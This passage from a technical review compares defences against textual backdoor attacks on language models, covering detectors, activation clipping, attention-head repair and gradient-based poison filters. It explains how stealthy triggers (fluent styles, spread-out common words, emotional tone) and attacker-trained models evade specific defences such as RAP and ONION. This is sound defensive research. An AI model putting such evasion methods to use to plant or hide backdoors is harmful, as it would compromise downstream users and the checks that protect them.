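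DAN's detection of BadNet also drops, from near-perfect in its original paper to an AUROC of 70.4% on SST-2 in *BadActs*. Inexperience with the method probably doesn't explain the drop, because Sishuo Chen, the first author of the DAN paper, is also an author of *BadActs*. *BadActs* used twice the poison rate for these triggers, five training epochs instead of three, and a different trigger sentence. Nobody has tested which of these changes, if any, caused the drop.

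### Why the studies disagree about RAP

RAP was the second-best detector in the DAN paper but did poorly in the other two studies. The results differ most for BadNet on SST-2, where RAP missed 0.6% of triggered texts in the DAN paper and 91% in OpenBackdoor's benchmark. For AddSent on SST-2, RAP's miss rates were similar, at 43.6% in the DAN paper and 46% in OpenBackdoor's benchmark, although in the benchmark it also rejected 27% of the clean texts.

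Half of the triggers in *BadActs* rewrite the text, which explains part of RAP's low average there but not the BadNet results.

The protected label is a more promising explanation. RAP measures how far a tuned word lowers the probability of one label, and Yang and colleagues apply the test only to texts that the model gives that label. If the protected label is "sports" and the model gives a clean business article a 0.1% probability of being about sports, no word can lower that probability by more than 0.1 percentage points, so the drop will be below any useful threshold. A program that skipped the check on the predicted label would therefore flag nearly every clean article about business, technology or world news.

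OpenBackdoor's figures closely match this pattern. Three quarters of AG News articles have one of the other three labels, and RAP rejected 73% to 75% of the clean articles for every trigger. On HSOL, which has two labels, it rejected about half of the clean posts for three of the four triggers. The same fault would explain the result when Cui and colleagues used RAP to filter unpoisoned AG News training data. A model trained on only one label's articles would be right about a quarter of the time, and the model trained on the filtered data had an accuracy of 25.1%.

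The threshold rule could explain the BadNet result on SST-2. The original procedure tunes the word again if the threshold is negative, but another implementation might skip this step. With a negative threshold, RAP flags a text only if the added word raises the probability of the protected label. It would then let through most clean texts, but also most triggered ones, because their probability hardly changes. This matches the FAR of 91% and FRR of 3% that Cui and colleagues report.

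The choice of which word to tune may matter too. Chen and colleagues tuned "cf" and used "mb", "bb" and "mn" as the BadNet triggers, while the triggers in the other two studies include "cf". If the researchers in those two studies also tuned "cf", they would have started from a word that the backdoored model had learned to associate with the target label, and lowering that label's probability would have been harder.

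These explanations are inferred from published results, and confirming them would require rerunning the code. They also don't fully account for the *BadActs* results. Yi and colleagues built their code on the OpenBackdoor package, so they may have inherited the same implementation, but AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Testing texts with every label would fit RAP's AUROC of 40.8% for BadNet on HSOL, since a score below 50% means that clean texts usually looked more suspicious than triggered ones. It fits less well with the 89.7% for BadNet on Yelp.

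Two of RAP's designers also co-wrote the DAN paper, so its favourable results for RAP come from people who knew the method well. Even in that paper, RAP's performance varied widely. Against NeuBA, an attack that plants a backdoor in a general-purpose model before anyone trains it for a task, RAP missed 93.1% of triggered texts on SST-2 and 0.05% on IMDB.

The evidence against RAP is more consistent for the rewriting triggers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests RAP and ONION on strengthened versions of the usual attacks. Both methods fail against AddSent, SynBkd and StyleBkd, while ONION still helps against BadNet.

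### Clipping abnormal activations

A detector that rejects a triggered review stops the attack but leaves the user without a label. Yi and colleagues try to recover the correct label by clipping abnormal activations. Their method learns a lower and an upper limit for every neuron in each layer's output. If a neuron's limits are −0.4 and 0.9, an activation of 0.3 stays as it is, while one of 2.6 becomes 0.9. The next layer receives the clipped values, so a correction early in the model affects every later layer.

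Narrow limits remove more of the trigger's effect but also distort clean text. The limits therefore start far outside the normal range, and training on clean validation texts narrows them by minimising

average (clipped output − original output)² + λ × total width of the limits.

The first term compares the model's scores for each label with and without clipping. The second penalises wide limits, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The method seeks the narrowest limits that keep accuracy on the validation texts above a chosen minimum, for example no more than 3% below its original level. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target label.

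Yi and colleagues compared this method with ONION and AttDef, the keyword defence that masks words with high attribution. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over the four datasets.

| Trigger | ONION | AttDef | BadActs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 25.8 | 28.7 | 9.9 |
| AddSent | 87.0 | 73.3 | 15.5 |
| SynBkd | 96.2 | 93.1 | 34.6 |
| StyleBkd | 91.5 | 89.8 | 35.7 |
| All four | 75.1 | 71.2 | 23.9 |

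(For SynBkd on SST-2, the paper prints 51.21% both as BadActs' ASR and as its accuracy on triggered texts. With two labels these must add up to 100%, and the paper's overall average also implies an ASR of 48.79%, which the table uses.)

BadActs also kept the highest clean accuracy, averaging 93.1%, compared with 88.9% for AttDef and 88.1% for ONION. Its clipping can weaken a trigger without removing a sentiment word, while the other two methods must delete or mask whole words. The comparison somewhat disadvantages AttDef, which works better with a list of suspicious words from the training data, but a user who has only downloaded a model cannot make such a list.

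Some of the errors counted in the remaining ASRs for rewriting triggers have nothing to do with the backdoor. On HSOL, BadActs left an ASR of 46.3% for SynBkd, only about seven points above the 39.7% of the same texts that an unpoisoned model misclassified. On SST-2, BadActs left an ASR of 57.7% for StyleBkd, while the unpoisoned model misclassified 19.6% of the texts, so the backdoor still had much of its effect.

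BadActs labelled 73.7% of all triggered texts correctly, compared with 28.4% for AttDef, 24.4% for ONION and 85.1% for unpoisoned models without a defence. This measure is more useful than the ASR to a user who needs a correct label, because on AG News a defence can lower the ASR by changing a triggered article's label from "sports" to another wrong one.

### Larger models and the cost of a strict threshold

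Researchers still use the same triggers with larger models. In 2026, for example, Chapagain and colleagues used BadNet, AddSent and SynBkd, and added each trigger to 10% of the training texts outside the target class. The most detailed recent comparison of detectors is from Hu and colleagues, who tested STRIP, DAN, NAS and their own detector against all four triggers but left out RAP.

Their results show that a detector with a high AUROC can still be nearly useless at a strict threshold. The table gives NAS's AUROC and FAR on SST-2, in per cent, with the threshold set to reject about 5% of clean texts.

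| Trigger | BERT | BART | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.1 / 0.3 | 94.6 / 80.9 | 87.6 / 82.6 | 94.2 / 83.2 |
| AddSent | 99.5 / 0.0 | 85.9 / 89.9 | 93.3 / 86.8 | 96.8 / 7.0 |
| SynBkd | 72.8 / 91.7 | 90.3 / 86.4 | 91.5 / 78.2 | 91.1 / 85.6 |
| StyleBkd | 81.9 / 60.2 | 99.7 / 0.0 | 97.7 / 9.3 | 98.0 / 0.1 |

For BadNet on BART, NAS ranked 94.6% of the pairs correctly but missed 80.9% of the triggered texts. This can happen if, for example, all triggered texts get the same score, 6% of clean texts look more suspicious, and the other 94% look less so. The AUROC is then 94%, but a threshold that rejects only 5% of clean texts misses every triggered text. Yi and colleagues avoid much of this problem by letting NAS flag 20% of clean texts, but a service that rejects flagged texts probably could not accept so many false alarms.

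The table also shows that results on BERT don't predict results on larger models. NAS caught nearly all the BadNet texts on BERT and few on the other three, while the opposite happened with StyleBkd.

Averaged over SST-2, Yelp and AG News, the FAR was 85.3% for STRIP, 48.4% for DAN, 32.5% for NAS and 6.3% for Hu and colleagues' own detector. DAN also rejected 40.6% of clean articles on AG News, about eight times the intended share, so its FAR of 23.0% there overstates how well it worked. Hu and colleagues' detector did much worse than its average in some SST-2 tests, missing 44.0% of the SynBkd texts on BERT and 32.1% of the BadNet texts on Llama.

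Activation clipping performed worse in Hu and colleagues' tests. The table compares the two papers' ASR and clean accuracy, in per cent, for BadActs on SST-2 with BERT.

| Trigger | Yi and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 18.9 / 89.8 | 37.8 / 82.4 |
| AddSent | 31.3 / 89.5 | 53.9 / 71.4 |
| SynBkd | 48.8 / 88.4 | 42.1 / 78.6 |
| StyleBkd | 57.7 / 89.2 | 45.6 / 76.9 |

Clean accuracy fell by 7 to 18 points more than in the original paper, and the advantage over ONION on insertion triggers nearly disappeared for BadNet. ONION's results have varied less. On SST-2 with BERT, BadNet's ASR under ONION was 20.5% in OpenBackdoor's benchmark, 25.8% in *BadActs* and 38.9% in *DUP*. AddSent's was between 93% and 96% in all three.

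Hu and colleagues repair the model by fine-tuning it to disagree with its old predictions on flagged texts and training it on clean ones. On BERT, this lowered the ASR to between 0.2% and 5.8% for all four triggers. For the rewriting triggers, this is lower than the ASR of any unpoisoned BERT model on SST-2 in the studies above. The repaired model may therefore have learned to avoid the target label when the trigger is present, instead of ignoring the trigger. With only two labels, disagreeing with "positive" means predicting "negative", so the repaired model might also misclassify positive reviews in biblical style. Researchers normally compute ASR only on texts outside the target class, so it doesn't measure these errors.

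When a model can explain its answers, a defender can check the explanations for signs of a trigger. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* prompts the classifier for a label and a short summary of its reasons, then scores how much of the summary comes from the input, partly by the share of its content words that also occur in the text. If a trigger has determined the label, the stated reasons may have little to do with the text's meaning. The defender needs 256 clean texts. Because each predicted label has its own threshold, the defender doesn't have to guess which label an attacker wants, as RAP's user does.

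In every case, across two 7-billion-parameter models and five datasets, this method had a higher AUROC and a lower remaining ASR than ONION and the other detectors compared. The attacks were BadNet, AddSent, EP and SOS. SOS inserts a combination of ordinary words in a natural-sounding sentence. As in the DAN paper, none of these attacks rewrites the text.

### Attention heads that become too similar

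Triggers can also change how a model distributes its attention. Each layer of BERT or Llama contains several attention heads, which compute how much each word draws on the others. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, found that heads in backdoored models become unusually similar when the input contains a trigger. They measured the cosine similarity between pairs of heads in Llama 2, where 1 means identical patterns. The 99th percentile rose from 0.915 on clean texts to 0.992 on BadNet texts, and from 0.885 to 0.972 on SynBkd texts. They suggest that many heads focus on the trigger because it is enough to determine the answer, whereas with clean text they focus on different parts of the text.

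When an incoming text produces abnormally similar heads, the defence uses that text to find and repair the heads responsible. It gives each head the safety score

s = 1 − (0.7c + 0.3g),

where c is the head's similarity to the most similar other head, and g measures its influence on the model's loss, with 1 for the most influential head. A head with c = 0.98 and g = 0.6 scores 0.13, and one with c = 0.3 and g = 0.2 scores 0.73. Heads below 0.3 count as suspicious and heads above 0.7 as safe. The influence term is there because some heads may be similar without having anything to do with the backdoor.

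The defence then trains the suspicious heads to match the average attention pattern of the safe ones. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on a few clean texts, with a learning rate 40 times higher for safe heads than for suspicious ones, so that the model can recover its accuracy without relearning the backdoor. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, before and after the repair.

| Model and dataset | BadNet | SynBkd |
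|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 99.7 → 11.2 | 94.2 → 15.7 |
| BERT, AG News | 99.1 → 9.9 | 95.0 → 11.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, SST-2 | 88.7 → 25.6 | 83.3 → 20.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, AG News | 82.3 → 28.1 | 81.3 → 30.5 |

In these eight cases, clean accuracy fell by at most 1.7 percentage points and sometimes rose. Most of the protection came from changing the suspicious heads. For BadNet on SST-2 with BERT, that step alone lowered the ASR to 18.4% but reduced clean accuracy from 92.7% to 83.4%. Fine-tuning alone preserved clean accuracy but left the ASR at 53.4%.

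The method worked about as well against SynBkd as against BadNet, unlike ONION and AttDef in all the studies above. But Jin and colleagues compared it only with three other model-repair methods, two of which prune neurons or attention heads. They report no FAR, FRR or AUROC for the similarity test, so it cannot be ranked against DAN or NAS as a detector of triggered texts.

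## Clean-label, fluent and adaptive triggers

Each of the four standard triggers leaves a sign that at least one family of defences can detect, such as BadNet's misplaced word or SynBkd's many sentences beginning with "when" or "if". An attacker who has read the defence papers can look for a trigger without these signs.

How well attackers can evade these defences depends on what they control. An attacker who only supplies training data can change the wording and labels of the examples. An attacker who trains the model and releases it for download can also change how the model represents triggered text and how strongly it reacts to the trigger.

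### Correct labels and fluent rewriting

*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) tested five defences against LLMBkd, a clean-label attack that needs no control over training. GPT-3.5 rewrites ordinary texts in a chosen style, and the content of each rewritten training text matches the target label. Five students checked a sample of SST-2 texts. By majority vote, they agreed with the intended sentiment of 98 of 100 texts in LLMBkd's biblical style, 97 of 100 unaltered reviews, and 78 of 100 texts that StyleBkd had put into biblical style. The rewritten texts are also more fluent than the originals. On SST-2, rewriting in the biblical style lowered GPT-2 perplexity by 224 on average, so ONION has little to detect.

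The victim model was RoBERTa and the poison rate was 1%, which is 69 examples on SST-2, 58 on HSOL, 72 on ToxiGen (a dataset of machine-written statements labelled for toxicity) and 1,080 on AG News. In the tests of defences, the attacker also knew what type of model the victim would train and used this to choose the most effective examples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the biblical style, in per cent.

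| Defence | SST-2 | HSOL | ToxiGen | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| BKI | 55.6 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| CUBE | 55.5 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 17.6 |
| ONION | 97.6 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| RAP | 95.1 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| STRIP | 96.1 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| REACT | 50.7 | 4.8 | 25.8 | 37.7 |

ONION, RAP and STRIP made almost no difference. BKI and CUBE had some success on SST-2, except against the slang of young internet users, where both left the ASR above 96%. CUBE did well only on AG News, where it lowered the ASR for all four tested styles to between 14% and 73%.

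Fluency explains only part of these failures. AddSent inserts the same sentence in every poisoned text, yet with correct labels and 1% poison, its ASR on AG News was still 99.9% after CUBE's filtering. CUBE was therefore better at detecting the fluent biblical style than the fixed sentence, probably because a style changes the representation of the whole text. In OpenBackdoor's benchmark, with 10% mixed-label poison, CUBE lowered AddSent's ASR on the same dataset to 0.6%.

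You and colleagues also propose a defence, REACT, for use once the defender has discovered the attack and identified its style. The defender writes new examples in that style with a different label, adds them to the training data and retrains the model. These "antidote" examples are correctly labelled, so on SST-2 they would be negative reviews in biblical English. The table shows the results with 0.8 antidotes for each poisoned example. On SST-2 that is 55 negative reviews alongside 69 positive ones, so only 56% of the biblical reviews are now positive and the style is a poor predictor of the label.

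The repair did not noticeably reduce clean accuracy. You and colleagues conclude that REACT outperforms all five other defences, but on AG News CUBE had a lower ASR for both the biblical style and the slang. The comparison also favours REACT because its user knows the style in advance, while the other methods have to find the poison. The results do not include an unpoisoned model, so some of the remaining ASR may be ordinary error. They did not test DAN or a filter based on word counts.

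### Why correct labels weaken clustering

Clustering relies partly on the mismatch between a poisoned text's content and its label. Clean-label attacks remove this mismatch by using correct labels, so only the trigger still separates the poisoned texts from their neighbours.

Clean labels also weaken the backdoor, because a model that can already predict "positive" from the praise in a review learns little from the trigger. You et al. give this as the reason easy examples make poor poison. It also suggests that training will separate triggered and clean representations less, and clustering depends on that separation.

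CUBE's results on AG News show that clustering can work even when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. That dataset had 1,080 poisoned examples, while the other three had between 58 and 72. A few dozen examples may be too few to form their own cluster, whatever their labels. The experiments did not vary the labels while keeping the number of examples constant, so they cannot show how much each factor contributed.

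Correct labels help hide the attack only until the model is in use. To exploit the backdoor, the attacker has to submit a negative review in biblical style, and its content then conflicts with the label the model gives it. Detectors that compare incoming text with clean text, such as DAN and NAS, should therefore suffer less from clean-label poisoning than training-time filters.

Correct labels don't hide a trigger from word counts either, since a word like "unto" would still occur almost only with the target label. But a trigger can go undetected if too few examples contain it. If "unto" occurred in all 69 poisoned SST-2 reviews and nowhere else, its z-score would be about 8, well below the cut-off of 18 that He and colleagues use. On AG News, a word that occurred in just 200 of the 1,080 poisoned articles and nowhere else would reach 24.

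### Styles that readers miss

People easily notice film reviews written in a biblical style. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) therefore uses a single feature of a style as the trigger, such as informal language with internet slang. Its attack, AttrBkd, turns "routine, harmless diversion and little else" into "It's just a chill, low-key distraction and that's about it". With 5% clean-label poison on SST-2, this trigger had an ASR of 97.3%, compared with 88.2% for LLMBkd's tweet style, which includes hashtags.

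You and Lowd also found that human readers failed to detect AttrBkd 64% of the time, LLMBkd 54%, SynBkd 38% and AddSent 22%. An automatic measure of paraphrase quality ranked AddSent best of the four, although readers found it the easiest to spot. A low automatic suspicion score is therefore weak evidence that a human reader would miss a trigger. You and Lowd report that AttrBkd also evades automated defences more effectively than the attacks it builds on.

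### Other sentence structures

SynBkd normally uses a single sentence template. Li and colleagues, who designed the detector that replaces words but keeps sentence structure, tested older detectors on five templates. One produces questions that begin with "why", and another produces sentences that begin with an adverb such as "maybe". They poisoned 20% of SST-2 and AG News and 10% of DBpedia. For BERT, the table gives each detector's recall, the percentage of triggered texts it catches, with ranges covering the five templates.

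| Detector | Trigger | SST-2 | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Templates | 2.1–9.3 | 3.1–25.1 | 1.8–18.4 |
| ONION | BadNet | 79.9 | 95.3 | 99.7 |
| STRIP | Templates | 0.1–0.8 | 8.7–30.4 | 0.9–43.1 |
| STRIP | BadNet | 13.6 | 23.6 | 2.8 |
| RAP | Templates | 0.0–8.3 | 0.0–0.3 | 0.1–1.7 |
| RAP | BadNet | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

STRIP and RAP had a recall of at most 50% on every syntactic template, and Li and colleagues conclude that neither is effective against syntactic triggers. Both methods also missed most BadNet texts, so their failure here has little to do with syntax. STRIP's best recall, 43.1% on DBpedia, came with a false rejection rate of 28.2%.

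RAP's results repeat a pattern from OpenBackdoor's benchmark. On AG News with AddSent, RAP caught every triggered text but rejected 73.8% of the clean ones, close to the share of articles outside any one label. Li and colleagues ran RAP and STRIP with the OpenBackdoor package, so the repeated pattern is probably not independent evidence against RAP. If the package applies RAP's test to texts with every predicted label, both sets of results have the same fault.

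Of the three methods, only ONION clearly failed because of the syntax, since it caught most BadNet texts in the same experiment. On AG News, its recall was highest for the templates with "why" (25.1%) and an opening adverb (16.4%). In those templates, a single word may make up much of the trigger, so deleting it can change the prediction.

### Many ordinary words at once

*BITE* (Yan, Gupta and Ren, 2022) spreads the trigger over many common words, including "just", "really", "even" and "film". The attack inserts or substitutes these words in texts that already have the target label, wherever a language model rates them as plausible. To exploit the backdoor, the attacker alters a negative review in the same way, for example by changing "I don't like this movie" to "I just really don't like this film". The prediction doesn't have to depend on any single word, and none of the words looks out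 of place.

With 1% poison on SST-2 and BERT as the victim model, BITE had an attack success rate (ASR) of 66.2% without a defence. The ASR was still 66.2% with CUBE, 65.3% with BKI, 63.2% with RAP, 62.9% with STRIP and 60.3% with ONION. The undefended attack is weaker than LLMBkd, so BITE's inconspicuous wording reduces its success somewhat.

BITE selects its words with the same z-score formula that He and colleagues use to find triggers, but their filter may still miss common words because these also appear in many clean reviews. Suppose "just" occurs in 300 clean reviews, half of them positive, and the attacker adds it to all 69 poisoned reviews. Then 59% of the reviews with "just" are positive, which gives a z-score of only 3.6. Many ordinary sentiment words score higher. Yan and colleagues propose their own defence, DeBITE, which removes potential trigger words from the training data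 instead of deleting whole examples. They report that it outperforms existing methods against BITE and also works against other attacks.

Li and colleagues also tested their own detector, which works well against syntactic triggers, against BITE. It caught only 14.0% of the triggered texts on SST-2 and 58.4% on AG News, although the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on both. They suggest that the detector fails because BITE's trigger varies from text to text. The detector would also replace words like "film" and "really", which weakens the trigger it is meant to detect. It caught more of StyleBkd's triggered texts, 47.4% on SST-2 and 78.2% on AG News.

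### Mood and emotion

*Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (Hou, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines two abstract features, the subjunctive mood and SynBkd's usual template, in sentences such as "If I were to do it, I would do it over and over again". On SST-2 with the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2, the ASR was 99.7% with both features and 86.7% with the subjunctive alone. A defence that changes only the sentence structure can therefore leave the subjunctive as a working trigger.

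Hou and colleagues tested their attack against ONION and two defences that paraphrase incoming text. They report that it resists ONION better than insertion triggers do and resists paraphrasing better than SynBkd does. But they did not make the attack hard to find in the training data. They poisoned 5% to 30% of each dataset, and a filter that counts words should detect that many sentences containing "were" and "would".

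A trigger based on emotional tone leaves fewer fixed words for a defence to count. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a language model to rewrite texts in one of four emotional tones, such as hostile or humble, while keeping the meaning. The attacker supplies only data, but pairs the rewritten texts with a chosen label or response, so this is not a clean-label attack. With 1% poisoned data, the ASR was at least 98.25% on AG News and TREC (a dataset of questions sorted by topic) for four models with about 7 billion parameters.

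The model responded to emotional tone as well as to surface features such as capital letters and exclamation marks. In tests on instructions instead of classification, adding capital letters to neutral text activated the backdoor 3.4% of the time, and adding capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji together activated it 45.3% of the time. When those features were removed from emotional text, the ASR was still 93.1%. It fell to zero when Liu and colleagues rewrote the emotional texts in a neutral tone.

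With Llama 2, the emotional trigger's ASR stayed at 100% on both classification datasets after ONION was applied. In the same tests, ONION lowered the ASR of a two-word trigger from 96.7% to 25.8% on AG News and from 97.6% to 48.8% on TREC. That backdoor needs both words, so deleting either one can disable it. Spreading a trigger over several words helps against ONION only if the backdoor still works when some are missing.

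CUBE found none of the emotional poison on TREC, and its AUROC was 49.99%, which is chance. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overlap between emotional and clean texts in the model's representations. But their plots of Llama 2's representations show the emotional texts in separate clusters, and they give this separation as their reason for choosing emotion as a trigger. CUBE also found none of the poison from three other attacks on TREC, two of which put a fixed phrase at the start of the text. Each attack used only 55 poisoned examples, so the amount of poison is a more likely explanation than the kind of trigger.

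The study does not test STRIP, RAP or the detectors based on distance from clean text. Its clean test sets also don't measure a risk that emotional triggers pose to the attacker. Honest users who write angry messages may activate the backdoor by accident and draw attention to it.

### Attackers who train the model

All the attacks above work through the training data alone. An attacker who trains the victim's model can also optimise it to defeat a particular detector. This threatens users who download finished models, but not those who filter the data and train the final model themselves.

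RAP relies on a gap in robustness between triggered and clean texts. *Backdoor Attack against NLP models with Robustness-Aware Perturbation defense* (2022) closes this gap by using adversarial training while the backdoor is being learned, so that the model is robust on clean text too. Clean and triggered texts then react similarly to perturbation, and RAP misses more triggered texts with every perturbation tested. The model loses some confidence on triggered texts but still gives them the target label, so the attack still works. The paper suggests that a second check with a different perturbation might help, but leaves this for future work.

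For DAN, Chen and colleagues trained backdoored BERT models on SST-2 with a penalty on the distance between triggered and clean representations. They gave the penalty a large weight and trained until it took full effect. The table compares false acceptance rates (%) without and with the penalty, at a false rejection rate of about 5%. The EP attack changes only the trigger word's embedding.

| Detector | BadNet | AddSent | EP |
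|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 0.0 → 1.5 | 0.3 → 10.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| RAP | 0.6 → 98.7 | 43.6 → 98.8 | 5.6 → 73.0 |
| ONION | 17.4 → 17.8 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 16.2 → 19.6 |
| STRIP | 98.0 → 83.2 | 91.9 → 79.7 | 99.6 → 97.4 |

The penalty reduced the distances overall, but triggered texts remained far from clean ones in some layers. DAN uses the largest distance from any layer, so one such layer is enough to expose the trigger. Chen and colleagues conclude that hiding a trigger in all layers at once is difficult.

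The penalty hurt RAP much more, although it was not aimed at RAP. If the model represents triggered texts more like clean ones, RAP's tuned word probably affects both in similar ways. ONION's results barely changed, because ONION doesn't use the victim model. An attacker can defeat it without controlling training, by putting a fluent trigger in the data. STRIP did slightly better with the penalty, but it had missed nearly everything without it, so this test is weak evidence of how STRIP would fare against an attack designed for it.

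Chen and colleagues did not test the penalty with a rewriting trigger. Their AddSent result also started from a favourable point, since later studies found that DAN struggled with AddSent even when the attacker did not try to evade the defence.

Yi and colleagues ran a similar test on BadActs, their method of clipping abnormal activations, and included both rewriting triggers. The attacker again controls training and adds a penalty that pulls the activations of triggered texts towards those of clean ones. The table gives BadActs' percentage accuracy on SST-2 without and with this penalty.

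| Trigger | Accuracy on triggered texts | Accuracy on clean texts |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 81.1 → 75.0 | 86.2 → 85.1 |
| AddSent | 68.8 → 67.3 | 83.3 → 83.5 |
| StyleBkd | 46.3 → 38.4 | 83.8 → 82.8 |
| SynBkd | 57.2 → 43.6 | 81.9 → 77.3 |

Yi and colleagues call the decline moderate and BadActs resistant to adaptive attacks. That is fair for the insertion triggers. For SynBkd, however, accuracy is 43.6%, and because there are only two labels, the attack succeeds the other 56.4% of the time, up from 42.8%. An unpoisoned model without a defence classified 81.8% of such texts correctly.

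The clean accuracies in this test are lower than in the paper's main results, where BadActs clips only the texts that NAS flags. This suggests that Yi and colleagues clipped every text here. They give no AUROC for NAS under the penalty, so whether an attacker could use the penalty to get triggered texts past NAS remains untested.

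## The comparison on generative language models

A classifier chooses one of a few labels, but a chat model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers fine-tune such models on instruction-response pairs. An attacker who supplies some of the pairs can put a trigger in the instruction and malicious text in the response.

Most of the defences above depend on labels. Activation clustering and CUBE work within one label at a time, but in a trivia dataset nearly every question has its own answer, so all the examples form a single group. Z-scores also need labels, and STRIP and RAP need class probabilities, whereas Llama 2 computes probabilities for 32,000 tokens at every step of its answer. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the gradient, a property of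 training examples that doesn't involve labels.

### GraCeFul

An example's gradient shows how each of the model's parameters would have to change to make its response more likely. If hundreds of poisoned responses contain the same malicious sentence, they should require similar changes, while clean responses require many different ones. Wu and colleagues' filter, GraCeFul, uses this difference to find poisoned examples.

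1. Pass each example through the model, before any fine-tuning, and compute the gradient for the last layer, which turns the final activations into a score for every token. In Llama-2-7B, this gradient is a matrix of 32,000 × 4,096 numbers.
2. Apply a two-dimensional discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. It rewrites the matrix as a sum of wave patterns, from slow to fast. A row such as 5, 5, 5, 5 has only a slow component, while 5, −5, 5, −5 is mostly fast.
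3. Keep the slowest eighth of the patterns in each direction, which is 1/64 of the numbers, and compress these to 32 numbers with principal component analysis.
4. Group the examples by hierarchical clustering, which merges the most similar groups until two remain.
5. Delete the smaller cluster and fine-tune the model on the larger one.

Wu and colleagues chose the cosine transform because earlier research found that models learn backdoors faster than ordinary tasks at low frequencies. It is unclear how much the transform contributes, because neighbouring columns of this matrix have no particular relation to each other, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. The choice of layer clearly matters. The filter left attack success rates (ASRs) of 60% to 99% when it used gradients from the first attention layer, but gradients from the last attention layer worked about as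 well as the default. Two other clustering algorithms, including k-means, also lowered the ASR to 0%.

GraCeFul doesn't need a model trained on the poisoned data, which saves time. On CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, filtering took 40 minutes, compared with 114 for CUBE. But like CUBE, GraCeFul assumes that poisoned samples are the minority, and like activation clustering, it always produces two clusters.

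### GradSentry and the entropy of a gradient

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, use gradients from the same layer but score each example separately. They skip the cosine transform and take the first eighth of the gradient's rows and columns. A singular value decomposition then splits this smaller matrix into independent directions and gives each a singular value, which measures its strength. GradSentry keeps the 16 largest values, σ₁ to σ₁₆, and computes

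pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

H = −(1/log 16) Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ.

The score H is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The four invented gradients below have four singular values each, so the divisor is log 4.

| Singular values | H |
|---|---|
| 20, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 |
| 17, 1, 1, 1 | 0.42 |
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0.92 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1.00 |

Multiplying all the values by ten would not change any score, so H measures how widely a gradient spreads, not how large it is.

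Poisoned examples score higher than clean ones. GradSentry fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and sets the threshold at the lowest point between the clean and poisoned peaks. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, it uses 0.7. A single fixed threshold would not suit every model, because the best value was about 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral but often around 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia.

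According to Zhao and colleagues, the scores differ because a poisoned example trains the model both to preserve the correct answer and to link the trigger to the malicious text, while a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does.

The formula for the gradient suggests a simpler explanation, that poisoned responses are longer. The gradient is a sum with one term per predicted token, and each term has only one non-zero singular value. If the loss covers only the response, a two-token answer produces a gradient with at most two non-zero singular values, so it cannot score above 0.25. The best threshold is about 0.75 on three of the four datasets tested, and scoring above 0.75 requires more than eight tokens. Answers to trivia questions are often a name or a date, and the attacks add a sentence to them. Testing a dataset with long clean answers, or an attack with short malicious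 ones, would show how much of GradSentry's success comes from length.

### Four datasets and four attacks

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7B at a 10% poisoning rate. They used four question-answering datasets: WebQA, with 3,401 training examples, and FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ, with 5,000 each. They trained the model with LoRA, which adds small matrices to the model and adjusts only those. The four attacks were BadNet, AddSent, StyleBkd and CBA, which puts different trigger words in different parts of the prompt, such as the instruction and the question. Every attack trained the model to add the same invitation to click a malicious link.

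The first table gives the range of ASRs across the four datasets and the clean accuracy averaged over all 16 combinations, both in per cent. CleanGen is a defence that compares the model's token probabilities with those of a second model while the model generates its answer.

| Defence | BadNet | AddSent | CBA | StyleBkd | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6–99.5 | 49.8–99.0 | 91.4–95.9 | 99.0–99.5 | 63.1 |
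| ONION | 5.9–96.4 | 1.1–96.8 | 1.5–93.0 | 92.6–99.3 | 49.2 |
| CleanGen | 0.0–0.2 | 0.0–0.2 | 0.0–0.3 | 0.0–0.2 | 35.4 |
| CUBE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| GraCeFul | 0.0 | 0.0–0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.4 |
| GradSentry | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |

ONION failed against StyleBkd, as it did on classifiers, but it also left BadNet's ASR above 91% on every dataset except WebQA. ONION is weak on long texts, and each question in CoQA and NQ comes with a passage. FreebaseQA has no passages, so ONION's failure there must have another cause.

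The three filters result in similar ASRs but differ more in which examples they delete. The next table gives the share of poisoned examples each filter caught and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of that share and the share of deleted examples that were poisoned.

| Dataset | CUBE caught / F1 | GraCeFul caught / F1 | GradSentry caught / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100 / 49–53 | 89–90 / 94–95 | 100 / 70–73 |
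| FreebaseQA | 100 / 37–40 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.8–99.9 |
| CoQA | 98–100 / 31–50 | 99–100 / 99.5–100 | 100 / 99.6–99.7 |
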